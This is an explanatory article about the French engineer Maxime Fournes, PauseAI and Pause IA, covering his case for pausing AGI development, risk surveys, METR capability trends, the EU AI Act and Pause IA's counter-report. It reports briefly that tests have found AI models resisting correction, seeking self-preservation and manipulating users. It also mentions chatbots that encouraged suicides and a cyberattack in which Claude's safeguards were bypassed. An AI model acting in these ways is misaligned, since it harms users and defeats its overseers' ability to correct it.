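# Maxime Fournes and Pause IA: from machine learning to campaigning for a pause in AI

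## From machine learning engineer to head of Pause IA

Maxime Fournes is a French machine learning engineer who now campaigns to halt the race towards ever more general AI systems. He led Pause IA, the French branch of the international PauseAI movement, until December 2025, when he became chief executive of PauseAI Global, the movement's central organisation. He gets much of his attention because he spent about ten years working in deep learning, the technique behind the systems he wants restricted. Deep learning involves training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

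Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the dangers of AI, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. National groups followed in more than a dozen countries, all asking for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. Pause IA is the French group, a non-profit association in Paris with its own board. It aims to warn citizens and public authorities about the AI race and push them to oppose it, according to *Pause IA*, its entry on makesense, a French jobs site.

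Fournes wants to stop the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In an interview for *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle*, a 2026 issue of the quarterly published by the Belgian economic research group Gresea, he defined AGI as a system that equals or exceeds humans on every dimension of intelligence that recognised tests can measure. He took this definition from *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Superintelligence usually means something further off, a system far beyond human ability in all domains. Fournes sees little difference between the two, because an AGI would already work around the clock, process information some fifty times faster than a person and run in as many copies as its owners could afford.

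Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Fournes considers it unsolved because engineers train neural networks rather than build them piece by piece, so they do not really know what a network has learned or how it will behave in a new situation. He defines an existential risk as an event that would kill more than 95% of humanity or permanently destroy its potential, and a catastrophic risk as one that would kill more than a million people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He puts the 2008 financial crisis in the second category.

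### A career in deep learning

Little information about Fournes's career is public. Gresea's interviewer introduced him as a former deep learning researcher and head data scientist, but Fournes did not say where he had held those posts. In a mid-2026 strategy essay, da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, he wrote that he had worked in deep learning for about ten years and had also worked in quantitative finance, which uses mathematical models to guide investing. The essay does not name his employers or give dates for any of his jobs.

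Fournes's years in finance influenced how he thinks about campaigning. He wrote that a fund manager who holds the same positions as everyone else is safe, because in a bad year the whole market is down and clients accept the excuse, while one who bets alone and loses takes all the blame and loses clients. Fournes thinks politicians who privately worry about AI stay quiet for much the same reason, and that a visible movement would make it less risky for them to speak up.

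None of this places Fournes at a company that trains large general-purpose models. His practical experience of machine learning gives his views some weight, but he can't describe the inside of OpenAI or Google DeepMind as a researcher who had left either company could. If he built trading models, they were specialised systems of the kind his proposed pause would not cover. The usual short account of him as an AI builder who turned against his own creation is therefore somewhat oversimplified.

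### The change of mind

Fournes told Gresea that the shift began in 2020, when he started to notice how fast AI was progressing. He had once thought very powerful models were about a hundred years away, but came to think they might arrive in five to ten. He took a sabbatical year to work through the implications and concluded that things were likely to go very badly unless people deliberately steered the technology. He then joined PauseAI.

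PauseAI's announcement of his appointment, *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, starts the story two years later. According to the announcement, his concern grew after the 2022 release of GPT-3.5 (the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT) and the boom that followed, which brought close risks most people had thought were decades away. He then took his sabbatical and joined the movement in November 2023.

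Fournes himself gave a third date in the 2026 essay, writing that he became convinced in 2023 that the race to superintelligence was the most severe and urgent danger of the time. He then spent about six months looking for where he could do the most good, chose PauseAI, and worked for it full-time without pay for two years.

These versions can all be true, since Fournes could have shortened his forecasts in 2020, started to worry in earnest in 2022 and become firmly convinced in 2023. The later dates are also fairly consistent. Six months before November 2023 is about May of that year, and two unpaid years from November 2023 end almost exactly when he was appointed in December 2025. The six months of searching would fit inside a sabbatical year.

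The 2020 date is harder to fit into the chronology. In the Gresea interview, Fournes goes straight from the realisation to the sabbatical without mentioning the years between, so a reader who saw only that version could easily think he had stopped work well before ChatGPT. He was probably shortening the story for an interviewer who had asked what prompted it.

There is very little independent evidence for this story. Every version of it comes from Fournes or from the organisation he now runs, dates from late 2025 or 2026, and cites nothing he wrote or said at the time. His early work as a volunteer is slightly better documented. An old, undated list of teams published by PauseAI names him as leader of the onboarding team, which helped newcomers find a project to join, and of a second team listed only as "Project MM". The movement then consisted almost entirely of volunteers, with about 1,500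 people on its Discord server. He therefore probably came up through the ordinary volunteer jobs, but this isn't evidence of what he believed in 2020 or 2022.

Fournes's career change seems to have involved a change in outlook as well as a forecast about AI. Replying to a discouraged reader on an internet forum, he wrote that it had taken him more than thirty years to snap out of cynicism and see that a single person can change the course of history.

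### Building Pause IA

According to da Rui and Fournes, most of PauseAI's national groups began with a single volunteer handing out flyers or writing to policymakers. A few others would join, and the group would set up weekly calls and its own Discord server. Most of these people had never organised anything political. Many groups depended on one or two volunteers, and some shut down when those volunteers moved away or got busy. Fournes spent most of his two unpaid years on the French group, and calls it the work he is proudest of.

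delaware's company podcast *AI*, which interviewed Fournes, introduces him as a co-founder of Pause IA. The other founder appears to have been Gilles Bréda, who is listed with Fournes as a contact in Pause IA's *Presentation Document*, a plan for a one-day conference in Paris just before the February 2025 summit. The volunteer group planned for more than 200 participants, at least ten partner organisations, a competition for young researchers and a presentation of its own draft for an international treaty.

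Fournes told Gresea that many people in PauseAI are technologists themselves, and that outsiders often mistake the movement for an anti-technology one. He also said that PauseAI strictly forbids violence, including damage to property, and immediately bans anyone who even jokes about destroying a data centre. He gave an ethical reason for this and a practical one, which is that senators and members of the European Parliament would not meet a group that had any link to sabotage.

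The association has since become more formally structured. PauseAI's undated advertisement for the top job, *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)*, offers a twelve-month contract at €45,000 to €60,000. The director coordinates with the French board but reports to the Organizing Director of PauseAI Global, an organisation outside France. The director is expected to refine the existing strategy rather than invent a new one.

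Nearly all the figures for Pause IA's growth come from the movement itself. When Fournes changed jobs in December 2025, PauseAI said the French group's protests had led to about 30 articles in the French press, and that many of his podcast appearances had passed 100,000 views. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes reported that the group had more than a hundred paying members, staff on its own payroll and ten new local groups since December. They call Pause IA the first PauseAI chapter able to sustain itself.

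Outside sources confirm that Pause IA is active but don't measure its size. According to the makesense listing, the association has not supplied any measurement of its impact. In the technology press, Boero (2026) reported on 6 November 2026, in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, that Pause IA was calling a march from the American embassy to the Chinese one on 14 November to demand an international treaty. The organisers' notice, L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, adds that the march was a joint event with a group called Stop The AI Race, with parallel marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington. It was timed for the days before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in China. Both texts were published before the march, so neither gives a turnout.

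Pause IA has about a hundred paying members, which is few for an association that national newspapers cover. This suggests that its reach so far has come more from press attention and from Fournes as a speaker than from the size of its membership.

### At the head of PauseAI Global

PauseAI announced in December 2025 that Fournes would become its chief executive and that Clémence Peyrot, previously a campaign manager at the animal advocacy organisation PAZ, would replace him as director in France. Fournes reports to a board chaired by Meindertsma, the founder. Gresea calls Fournes the president of PauseAI, but his title is CEO, and his forum profile still listed it in September 2026. The latest confirmation of Peyrot's role is a PauseAI leadership list from February 2026. PauseAI US is a separate entity with its own leadership and approach, so Fournes's authority does not extend to the United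 States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

He spent most of his first months reorganising PauseAI. Until then, around twenty people had shaped its direction, with a different subset attending each meeting. A small paid executive team replaced them, and senior volunteers can give their views through an advisory council. The national groups now form a federation under a common charter. Each runs its own affairs but may not contradict the shared positions, and the centre can revoke its licence to use the PauseAI name. Da Rui and Fournes present this as a way to keep the movement from drifting off its purpose as it grows fast, and to prevent violent factions from attaching themselves to it.

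Most of the public events took place in February 2026. In London, about 300 people marched from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Da Rui and Fournes call it the largest AI safety protest to date. Only a handful of people had come to the first PauseAI protest in 2023. PauseAI organised the march with groups concerned about AI's current harms.

About eighty people from fifteen countries attended a training conference in Brussels, and PauseAI called a demonstration outside the European Parliament for 23 February to ask the EU to open negotiations on a global treaty. Fournes also addressed eight members of the Parliament, alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell. One of them, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support, which is close to Fournes's own argument for having a movement.

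A campaign around the AI summit in India that month involved twelve national groups and produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. PauseAI used a new tool, Activoice, which lets supporters send a personalised message in under a minute and gave the organisation its first real participation figures. A second joint campaign used fears about jobs to introduce the larger risks. In France, it led to simultaneous demonstrations in three cities and, by the group's estimate, more than a thousand emails to decision-makers.

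It is hard to say how much of this is Fournes's doing. He and da Rui acknowledge that the most visible results of early 2026 were largely planned before he took over, and that the national groups delivered them while the new central team provided staff, money and connections. The reorganisation is more clearly his, but it had not yet had any effect they could measure.

By September 2026 Fournes had also posted an appeal titled *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything.*, written after a week of surging public interest in AI safety. He urged people who work in the field to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and policymakers, joining protests and speaking out. He also called for the United States and China to negotiate a treaty and for Britain to convene a summit.

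PauseAI's weak point is money. It had spent less than $600,000 in total since 2023, while Fournes noted that the Future of Life Institute, a much larger American non-profit in the same field, spent $17 million in 2024 alone. In mid-2026 he and da Rui wrote that PauseAI's funds would run out in October, that $300,000 a year would keep the executive team going, and that about $1 million would let PauseAI grow as planned. Fournes later reported a donation that would extend the funds to about December 2026. He wrote that if the money ran out, volunteers would run PauseAI again.

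## Why Fournes wants a pause, and what kind

Fournes explained his reasons most fully in a late 2025 interview with Gresea. He starts from the point that engineers train neural networks without really knowing what the networks have learned. An algorithm adjusts a network's internal numbers until the outputs look right. The resulting network works, but nobody can read it, so Fournes calls it a black box. Its makers therefore can't be sure that it has learned the goal they meant to give it.

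He thinks the problem grows with capability. When a weak system pursues a slightly wrong goal, people usually notice and correct it. A stronger one has more ways of reaching the wrong goal, including ways its makers didn't foresee. Hugues Bersini of the Université libre de Bruxelles, whom Gresea interviewed for the same issue, gives the example of an AI that diverts a hospital's electricity to increase its own output. Fournes says dozens of tests have already found current models trying to preserve themselves, resisting correction and manipulating users, which he considers early signs of the problem.

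AGI would then be a point of no return. A system that is superhuman at programming is also superhuman at hacking, where Fournes thinks attackers have the advantage. Even without an attack, people would gradually hand over all decisions to AI. If the systems' goals then turned out to be wrong, nobody could fix them. So alignment has to be solved before AGI is built. Fournes sees no clear way to solve it, even in the distant future, and concludes that the race has to stop until there is one.

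People with far more inside knowledge accept much of this argument. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence it builds without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The weakest step is probably Fournes's claim that we know "with certainty" that more powerful AI is harder to control. Tests show that current models behave in unwanted ways, but not that this must get worse as models improve, and better methods could in principle keep up. Safety leaders at a summit in early 2026 were still debating how well alignment was going and whether AI systems could do the research themselves, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

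### Three kinds of risk

Fournes divides the dangers into three classes. The first is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm through cyberattacks, biological weapons or mass disinformation. His main example is an attack that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had disclosed three weeks before the interview. The attackers, whom he identifies with China, bypassed Claude's safeguards and used it to target about thirty companies with very little human work.

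Systemic risks come from giving everyone access to powerful AI at once, even if nobody intends harm. They include job losses too fast for society to adapt to, public information becoming unreliable, and growing dependence on systems nobody understands.

Accidental risks are those in which an AI does something its makers did not want. Fournes considers this the best-supported and most worrying part of the research. He includes the cases of teenagers who killed themselves after forming emotional bonds with chatbots that ended up encouraging them to do it, because no developer intended that.

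The cyberattack and the suicides were real harms, but they are imperfect arguments for his pause because they involved existing systems, which it would leave in service. The pause would stop the next generation from being worse. Someone mainly worried about today's chatbots would need his other proposals, such as a way to withdraw a dangerous model quickly.

### The 30% figure

Fournes told Gresea that AI safety researchers put the probability of human extinction from AI at about 30% on average. He added that even a tenth of that figure, 3%, would justify an unprecedented mobilisation.

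He gave no source for the 30%. It probably comes from a small 2021 survey, because a preview copy of PauseAI's website describes its figure for safety researchers as the mean from 44 people that year. The survey went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind and several non-profit and university groups, and 44 (38%) replied. Their mean answer was about 30% to the first of two questions and about 40% to the second. The medians were 20% and 30%.

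In both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that "the overall value of the future" would be drastically less than it could have been, not how likely extinction was. In the first question the cause was too little technical safety research, and in the second it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. One respondent pointed out that a future far better than the present could still count if it fell well short of what was possible. The questions also had no end date. Fournes reports the average fairly, but he attaches it to a much narrower and more frightening outcome than the one respondents were estimating.

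He also argues that safety researchers are credible because many gave up salaries in the millions at commercial laboratories to work for non-profits. That may be true of many, but some of the 44 worked at OpenAI.

A newer survey, conducted after the interview, gives him better support. In February 2026, 59 people who attended the safety summit estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a mean of 34% and a median of 25%. The question still combines two outcomes, and one respondent put extinction alone below 10%. The summit was also about existential risk, so nearly everyone invited already took the danger seriously. One critic said the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.

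AI researchers in general are less pessimistic. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean, which is a reason to be careful with averages like the one Fournes uses.

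Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized this larger survey for the framing of its questions and its funding links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds fairly convincingly to another suspicion, that unworried researchers gave up halfway through. 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and the median would still be 5% if all the dropouts had been the least concerned people in the sample.

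Researchers can also give a 5% estimate without thinking about extinction very much. According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, when a British team asked AI researchers about their concerns, existential risk did not make the top ten and only 3% named it as their greatest worry. That figure is a share of researchers, not a probability of extinction, and it doesn't contradict the other survey, but it does suggest that most of the profession has different priorities from Fournes.

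His fallback figure of 3% still holds up fairly well, since most respondents to the 2023 survey gave 5% or more. Katja Grace, who co-wrote the survey, said that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. Fournes's argument would be stronger if he started from the 5% and left out the 30%.

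### What a 3% chance would justify

The world has about 8.2 billion people. A 3% chance that all of them die is equivalent, in expected deaths, to 246 million people:

0.03 × 8.2 billion = 246 million

That is roughly 250 times Fournes's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is one million deaths. At 30% the figure would be about 2.5 billion. Neither figure includes people who would otherwise have been born later, so both would be larger for anyone who gives weight to future generations, as Fournes does when he counts the permanent destruction of humanity's potential as an existential risk.

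The argument depends on the probability being at least a percent or so, and some well-informed people think it is far lower. In a forecasting tournament of subject experts and people with strong prediction records, estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, according to a comment on the February 2026 survey. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is about 8,000, which would make AI an ordinary safety problem. Past data can't settle which estimate is right, because nobody has built an AGI.

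The calculation also assumes that a small chance of an enormous loss should count as much as a certain loss with the same expected value. Governments partly accept this when they regulate nuclear power. Most people would still hesitate to make any sacrifice, however large, to avoid a risk whose probability is mostly guesswork.

The bigger gap in Fournes's argument is between mobilisation and a pause. The case for a pause depends on how much it would lower the risk, and he gives no estimate. If a pause cut the risk from 3% to 2%, it would save about 82 million lives in expectation, which would justify delaying a great deal of progress. If it only postponed the same danger, or let a less careful developer take the lead, the gain could be zero or negative. A 3% risk could equally justify a huge alignment programme without a pause. His case for a pause therefore also depends on his earlier claim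 that control is falling behind capability with no solution in sight.

### Is the field unanimous?

Fournes says that AI safety, a field about fifteen years old, has unanimously concluded that AI poses catastrophic and existential risks to humanity. This is nearly true in a weak sense, since the lowest answer in the February 2026 survey was 5%, so nobody in that group thought the danger negligible. But people mostly enter the field because they already think the risk is serious, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than the same agreement among, say, physicists would be.

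Respondents agree much less about the size of the risk. Answers in 2026 ranged from 5% to 95%. In 2021 one respondent gave about 2% to both questions and another gave more than 95%. The organiser of the 2021 survey had predicted that at least 80% of researchers at the main safety groups would put the risk above 10%, but 58% of respondents from those groups did.

They also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 researchers divided their probabilities among five scenarios and an "other" category. Overall, they rated the scenarios about equally likely, although individual researchers held strong and conflicting views. People as alarmed as Fournes do not all favour his remedy. Respondents in February 2026 leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, while 73% wanted more work on people using AI to seize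 power. One asked for "much more" effort on a slowdown or pause. Advocacy and policy work were among the fields respondents most wanted to expand, which suits PauseAI.

### Why he thinks regulation comes too late

Fournes thinks that regulating harms as they appear, instead of pausing AI development, would fail because AI moves faster than law. He told Gresea that the length of the tasks AI can complete alone doubles every four to seven months, and that it had gone from 30 minutes to two hours in the previous year. Analysing a new risk takes about six months, and regulating it takes another one or two years. At his rates, task length would grow between about sixfold and 180-fold in that time, so lawmakers would always be dealing with obsolete models.

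His numbers come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which METR calls a time horizon. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. The horizon is often misread as how long the model can work by itself, an error that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects. Fournes's figures are right, but his talk of "autonomous tasks" lasting two hours invites that misreading.

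The doubling rate is right too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a long-run doubling time of seven months, possibly falling to four months in 2024. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at about 135 days, or four and a half months, for 2025.

If anything, Fournes was too cautious. His figure of two hours was close to METR's measurement for GPT-5, about two hours and 17 minutes. By the end of December 2025, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about four hours and 49 minutes (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*). In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reported about 12 hours for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model.

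METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that length had grown from the two hours Fournes quoted, even at his fastest rate, it would have reached only about 15 hours by then.

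The exact lengths are less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour, so part of the earlier growth was easier than it looked. This doesn't weaken Fournes's argument much, because his comparison starts at 30 minutes, where longer tasks do become steadily harder.

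The measure's omissions matter more. Most of METR's older tasks were self-contained and had answers a computer could check. The November update added some that required judgment, and models did badly on them. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

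Fournes sometimes claims much more than the data support. He told Gresea that new models do in an hour programming work that used to take a month, which is hard to reconcile with his own figure of two hours. He also says that exponential growth in capability brings exponential growth in risk. Nobody has measured risk in this way, and it could rise in jumps, or more slowly if safeguards improve. His point about slow regulation doesn't depend on that claim, only on models changing a great deal within two years, which they plainly have.

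### What would stop and what would continue

Fournes wants to pause only development aimed at AGI or superintelligence. People could keep using existing systems, and research would shift towards specialised AI for fields such as medicine, science and education. He prefers specialised systems because they are easier to understand, audit and predict.

Laboratories would also have to meet the standards of other dangerous industries. Before it can operate, a company in aviation or nuclear power has to model the risks, accept independent evaluation and show that the danger is below an acceptable level. Much more money would go to alignment research. Meanwhile, citizens' conventions, public consultations and parliaments would debate what kind of future people want.

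Fournes sets two conditions for resuming work towards AGI. The first is to solve alignment, by which he means being able to demonstrate that an AI pursues exactly the goal its makers gave it, respects human values and will not cause unforeseen harm. The second is to solve governance. Whoever controls an AGI could automate all human work and make decisions at superhuman speed, so he wants agreement on who would control it, how to share the wealth and how to prevent an extreme concentration of power. He thinks these questions have to be settled before AGI is built, because afterwards the balance of power would already be fixed.

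These conditions are very demanding. Aviation regulators require the risk from a new plane to be below a threshold, because no manufacturer can prove that it will have no unanticipated harmful effects. Fournes recommends the same kind of standard for AI companies during the pause, but he would apparently hold AGI to a stricter one, and he does not say who would decide that developers had met it. The governance condition is vaguer still, since societies have argued for centuries about how to share wealth.

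In practice, this pause is a ban that could be lifted. Fournes more or less accepts that, since he says humanity should be free to decide *whether*, as well as how, to create entities more intelligent than itself.

The line between general and specialised AI would also be hard to draw. Fournes praises specialised systems, but the programming models that worry him most are general-purpose models that are very good at code. A company could train a larger one and describe it as a programming tool. Regulators would need a test that doesn't depend on what a developer says it is building.

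### His rules and the EU AI Act

The first rule Fournes proposes partly deals with this by requiring companies to get permission before training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is only a rough guide to capability, so a large specialised model might need a permit while an efficient general one did not. But regulators can measure computing power before training starts and without asking about anyone's intentions. He also wants independent safety evaluations before release, instead of companies certifying themselves, and an emergency procedure for withdrawing a model that shows unexpected dangerous abilities. Because the leading companies are American and Chinese, he thinks Europe can't do this alone and that an international treaty will eventually be necessary. He thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to impose the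 pause worldwide.

Fournes supports the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as a first step. He told Gresea that if Europe can't apply a law this moderate, it has no chance of managing anything stronger. But he considers the Act insufficient, mainly because it classifies AI by use rather than capability, which he compares to regulating cars by their colour instead of their power. Facial recognition counts as high-risk and a chatbot as low-risk, although the model behind a chatbot might write poems or plan cyberattacks.

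This is only partly right. Much of the Act regulates AI by its use, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, a few months before the interview. The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines by their high-impact capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

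He is right that the Act sets no limit on that power. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on extra duties but doesn't need permission to train, even for a model ten times larger the next year. His other two domestic proposals already exist in a weaker form. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but the Act doesn't require an evaluation before every release. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

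Fournes's complaint about delay is fair as well. The Act let the Commission enforce the rules for general-purpose models only from August 2026, and gave developers until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply. At the pace METR measured in late 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about tenfold between those two dates.

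## Campaigns in France: the counter-report, the Paris summit and the press

Fournes directed Pause IA's most detailed work, a 96-page counter-report attacking the French government's AI Commission. The government had asked this group of experts, chaired by the former telecoms executive Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, how France should respond to AI. The Commission published its answer, *AI: Our Ambition for France*, on 13 March 2024. Pause IA gave its counter-report a matching title, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France").

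The Commission wanted the French to stop demonising AI without idealising it. It expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic jump in economic growth. It began its introduction by pointing out that AI dates back to the 1950s and that people already use it everywhere, which makes the technology sound familiar and manageable.

French politicians mostly saw AI the same way. Aghion and Bouverot presented the report to members of parliament on 26 March 2024. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing, a Senate delegation was then preparing its own series of reports on AI, the first on taxes, welfare benefits and fraud, and later ones on health, education, the environment and the regions. These all concerned how to use AI, whereas Pause IA wanted the state to ask whether anyone could control it.

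### The charges

The counter-report's publication date is unclear. An English draft of its summary, *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, seems to date from about September 2024 and still has blanks for the numbers of supporting experts and organisations, so the finished version probably came out that autumn or later.

The draft makes seven criticisms. The main one is that the Commission disregarded experts who warn of catastrophic risks and gave no reason. Pause IA also accused it of leaving out the whole scientific field of AI safety. That would be a strange omission for a government commission in March 2024. Four months earlier, at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, France had signed a declaration accepting that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, so the Commission should have explained any disagreement.

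Pause IA weakens this point by overstating it. The draft refers variously to "a significant portion of AI experts", to a majority of AI *safety* experts and, in the list of criticisms, to the majority of AI experts in general. The claim about safety experts is easy to defend, but the claim about AI experts in general is much harder to defend because AI researchers as a whole are far less worried than safety specialists.

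Pause IA also criticised the Commission for not anticipating progress, writing that it judged every risk by what AI had already done, as if development were about to stop. This is a little unfair, because the Commission's introduction describes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) as a major turning point. But recognising that a technology has just changed is different from planning for it to change again. Later progress supported the criticism. By late 2026, AI models could complete software tasks that take a person a working week, and a risk assessment based on the chatbots of early 2024 would have missed nearly all of that progress.

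Pause IA accused the Commission of openly manipulating data on jobs. According to the draft, the Commission called one research approach inconclusive and then, two sentences later, said it showed a "positive effect on employment". It also cited a study that put the risk of AI replacing work at 30%, and still concluded that the effect would be positive. If the draft describes these passages correctly, the reasoning is poor, but that doesn't show manipulation, which requires intent. The Commission's overall forecast was also more cautious than the draft suggests. It predicted no mass unemployment, which could still be true if many people lost their jobs.

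This dispute involves a real difficulty in interpreting studies of employment, which often find that companies adopting new technology go on to hire more people. Those companies may be taking customers from competitors that then shrink, so hiring at a single company is weak evidence about employment in the country as a whole. An expert commission should have explained this, and a critic could have made the point without alleging bad faith.

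Pause IA's most specific complaint is that the Commission confused two public appeals from 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

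The difference matters because many people accepted the statement and rejected the letter. Someone who confuses the two can dismiss the warning about extinction by arguing that a six-month pause is impractical. Confusing them also hides the most awkward fact for a sceptic, that the people building the most powerful systems had signed the warning.

The remaining examples are weaker. Pause IA objected that the Commission spent only two sentences on cybersecurity risks when AI already beat 88% of human hackers in certain competitions. That does look thin, especially after the 2025 cyberattack in which Claude carried out most of the attack. But competitions are a poor guide to how well AI can break into a defended network, and the draft does not name them. Pause IA also criticised the Commission for claiming without a source that AI does not threaten originality in the arts, but in reply it cited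 "alarming reports" without naming them.

### Conflicts of interest

Pause IA blamed most of these failings on the Commission's membership. Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Arthur Mensch runs Mistral AI, France's leading developer of large models, and Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, had become an adviser to Mistral and held shares in it. All three had an obvious interest in public investment and light regulation, which is a serious problem for a body that advises the state on both.

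The draft goes further and says that industry representatives favourable to poorly regulated AI dominated the Commission. That is too strong, because although about half of the members came from companies, the others included public-sector researchers, a law professor and a trade unionist. Pause IA's claim that no member was a specialist in AI safety is better supported. A government can reasonably put company executives on an advisory body if it also appoints people who will challenge them, but the Commission had nobody to do so on AI safety.

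Pause IA asked the government to do four things: remove the conflicts of interest and broaden the Commission's expertise, consult AI safety experts urgently, publish an addendum on the risks the Commission had ignored, and open a public debate. The first request came after the Commission had delivered its report. None of the requests was for a pause, Pause IA's main policy, so someone who opposed a pause could still support them.

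### How much authority the counter-report has

Pause IA says volunteers spent about 400 hours on the counter-report, with no outside funding. That is ten weeks of full-time work for one person, or about four hours a page. This is enough time to check another group's references and find contradictions, but not to produce independent forecasts of employment or cybersecurity. The counter-report is much better as a critique than as an alternative assessment.

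Fourteen experts endorsed the counter-report, though some endorsed only one section and one said that he did not necessarily favour a pause. Pause IA did not ask any of them to validate the recommendations, and it deserves credit for disclosing this. The endorsements show that specialists found Pause IA's criticisms respectable enough to put their names to, but they are not evidence that all 14 supported its programme.

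Pause IA also had an interest of its own, since it exists to persuade people that AI is dangerous. It was unlikely to conclude that the Commission had got the risks about right. The counter-report is therefore best judged by the errors it identifies, most of which readers can check against the Commission's text.

The Commission does not seem to have replied. Aghion and Bouverot's hearing in parliament took place months before the draft summary, so it was not a response to it. The government also does not appear to have acted on any of the four requests. A small volunteer group would have been easy to ignore, and replying would have given it publicity.

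### The Paris summit

President Emmanuel Macron soon made Bouverot his special envoy for the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. She was now preparing the main international meeting on AI, after Pause IA had accused her report of ignoring AI safety.

This was the third summit in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued with South Korea in Seoul in 2024. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, but the organisers had dropped "safety" from the title by the Seoul meeting. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of a hearing with Bouverot, the Paris summit aimed to make AI more concrete through examples from fields such as health and industry, win France and Europe international recognition in AI, and reach a consensus on inclusive development. The organisers planned to announce a foundation for AI in the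 public interest.

Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025) lists the summit's five main themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came mainly under trust in AI, which also covered other subjects.

Pause IA planned its own conference to influence the summit, under the working title "Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI". It was to run from 9:30 to 17:30 on 8 or 9 February, in a Paris auditorium that Pause IA had not yet confirmed. Pause IA hoped to attract politicians, researchers, specialist journalists and the general public, and to film the talks. There seems to be no public record that the forum took place. The figure of more than 200 participants is a target from the planning document, not an attendance count.

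The international movement organised protests for 7 to 11 February. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed Paris and 17 other cities, including London, New York, Kinshasa and Melbourne, though the details for Zürich and Milan were still to come. Twelve of the 18 cities were in Europe, including three in Norway, so the list probably reflects where PauseAI had keen volunteers more than where governments make decisions about AI. No turnout figures for Paris or for the protests as a whole seem to have followed the announcement.

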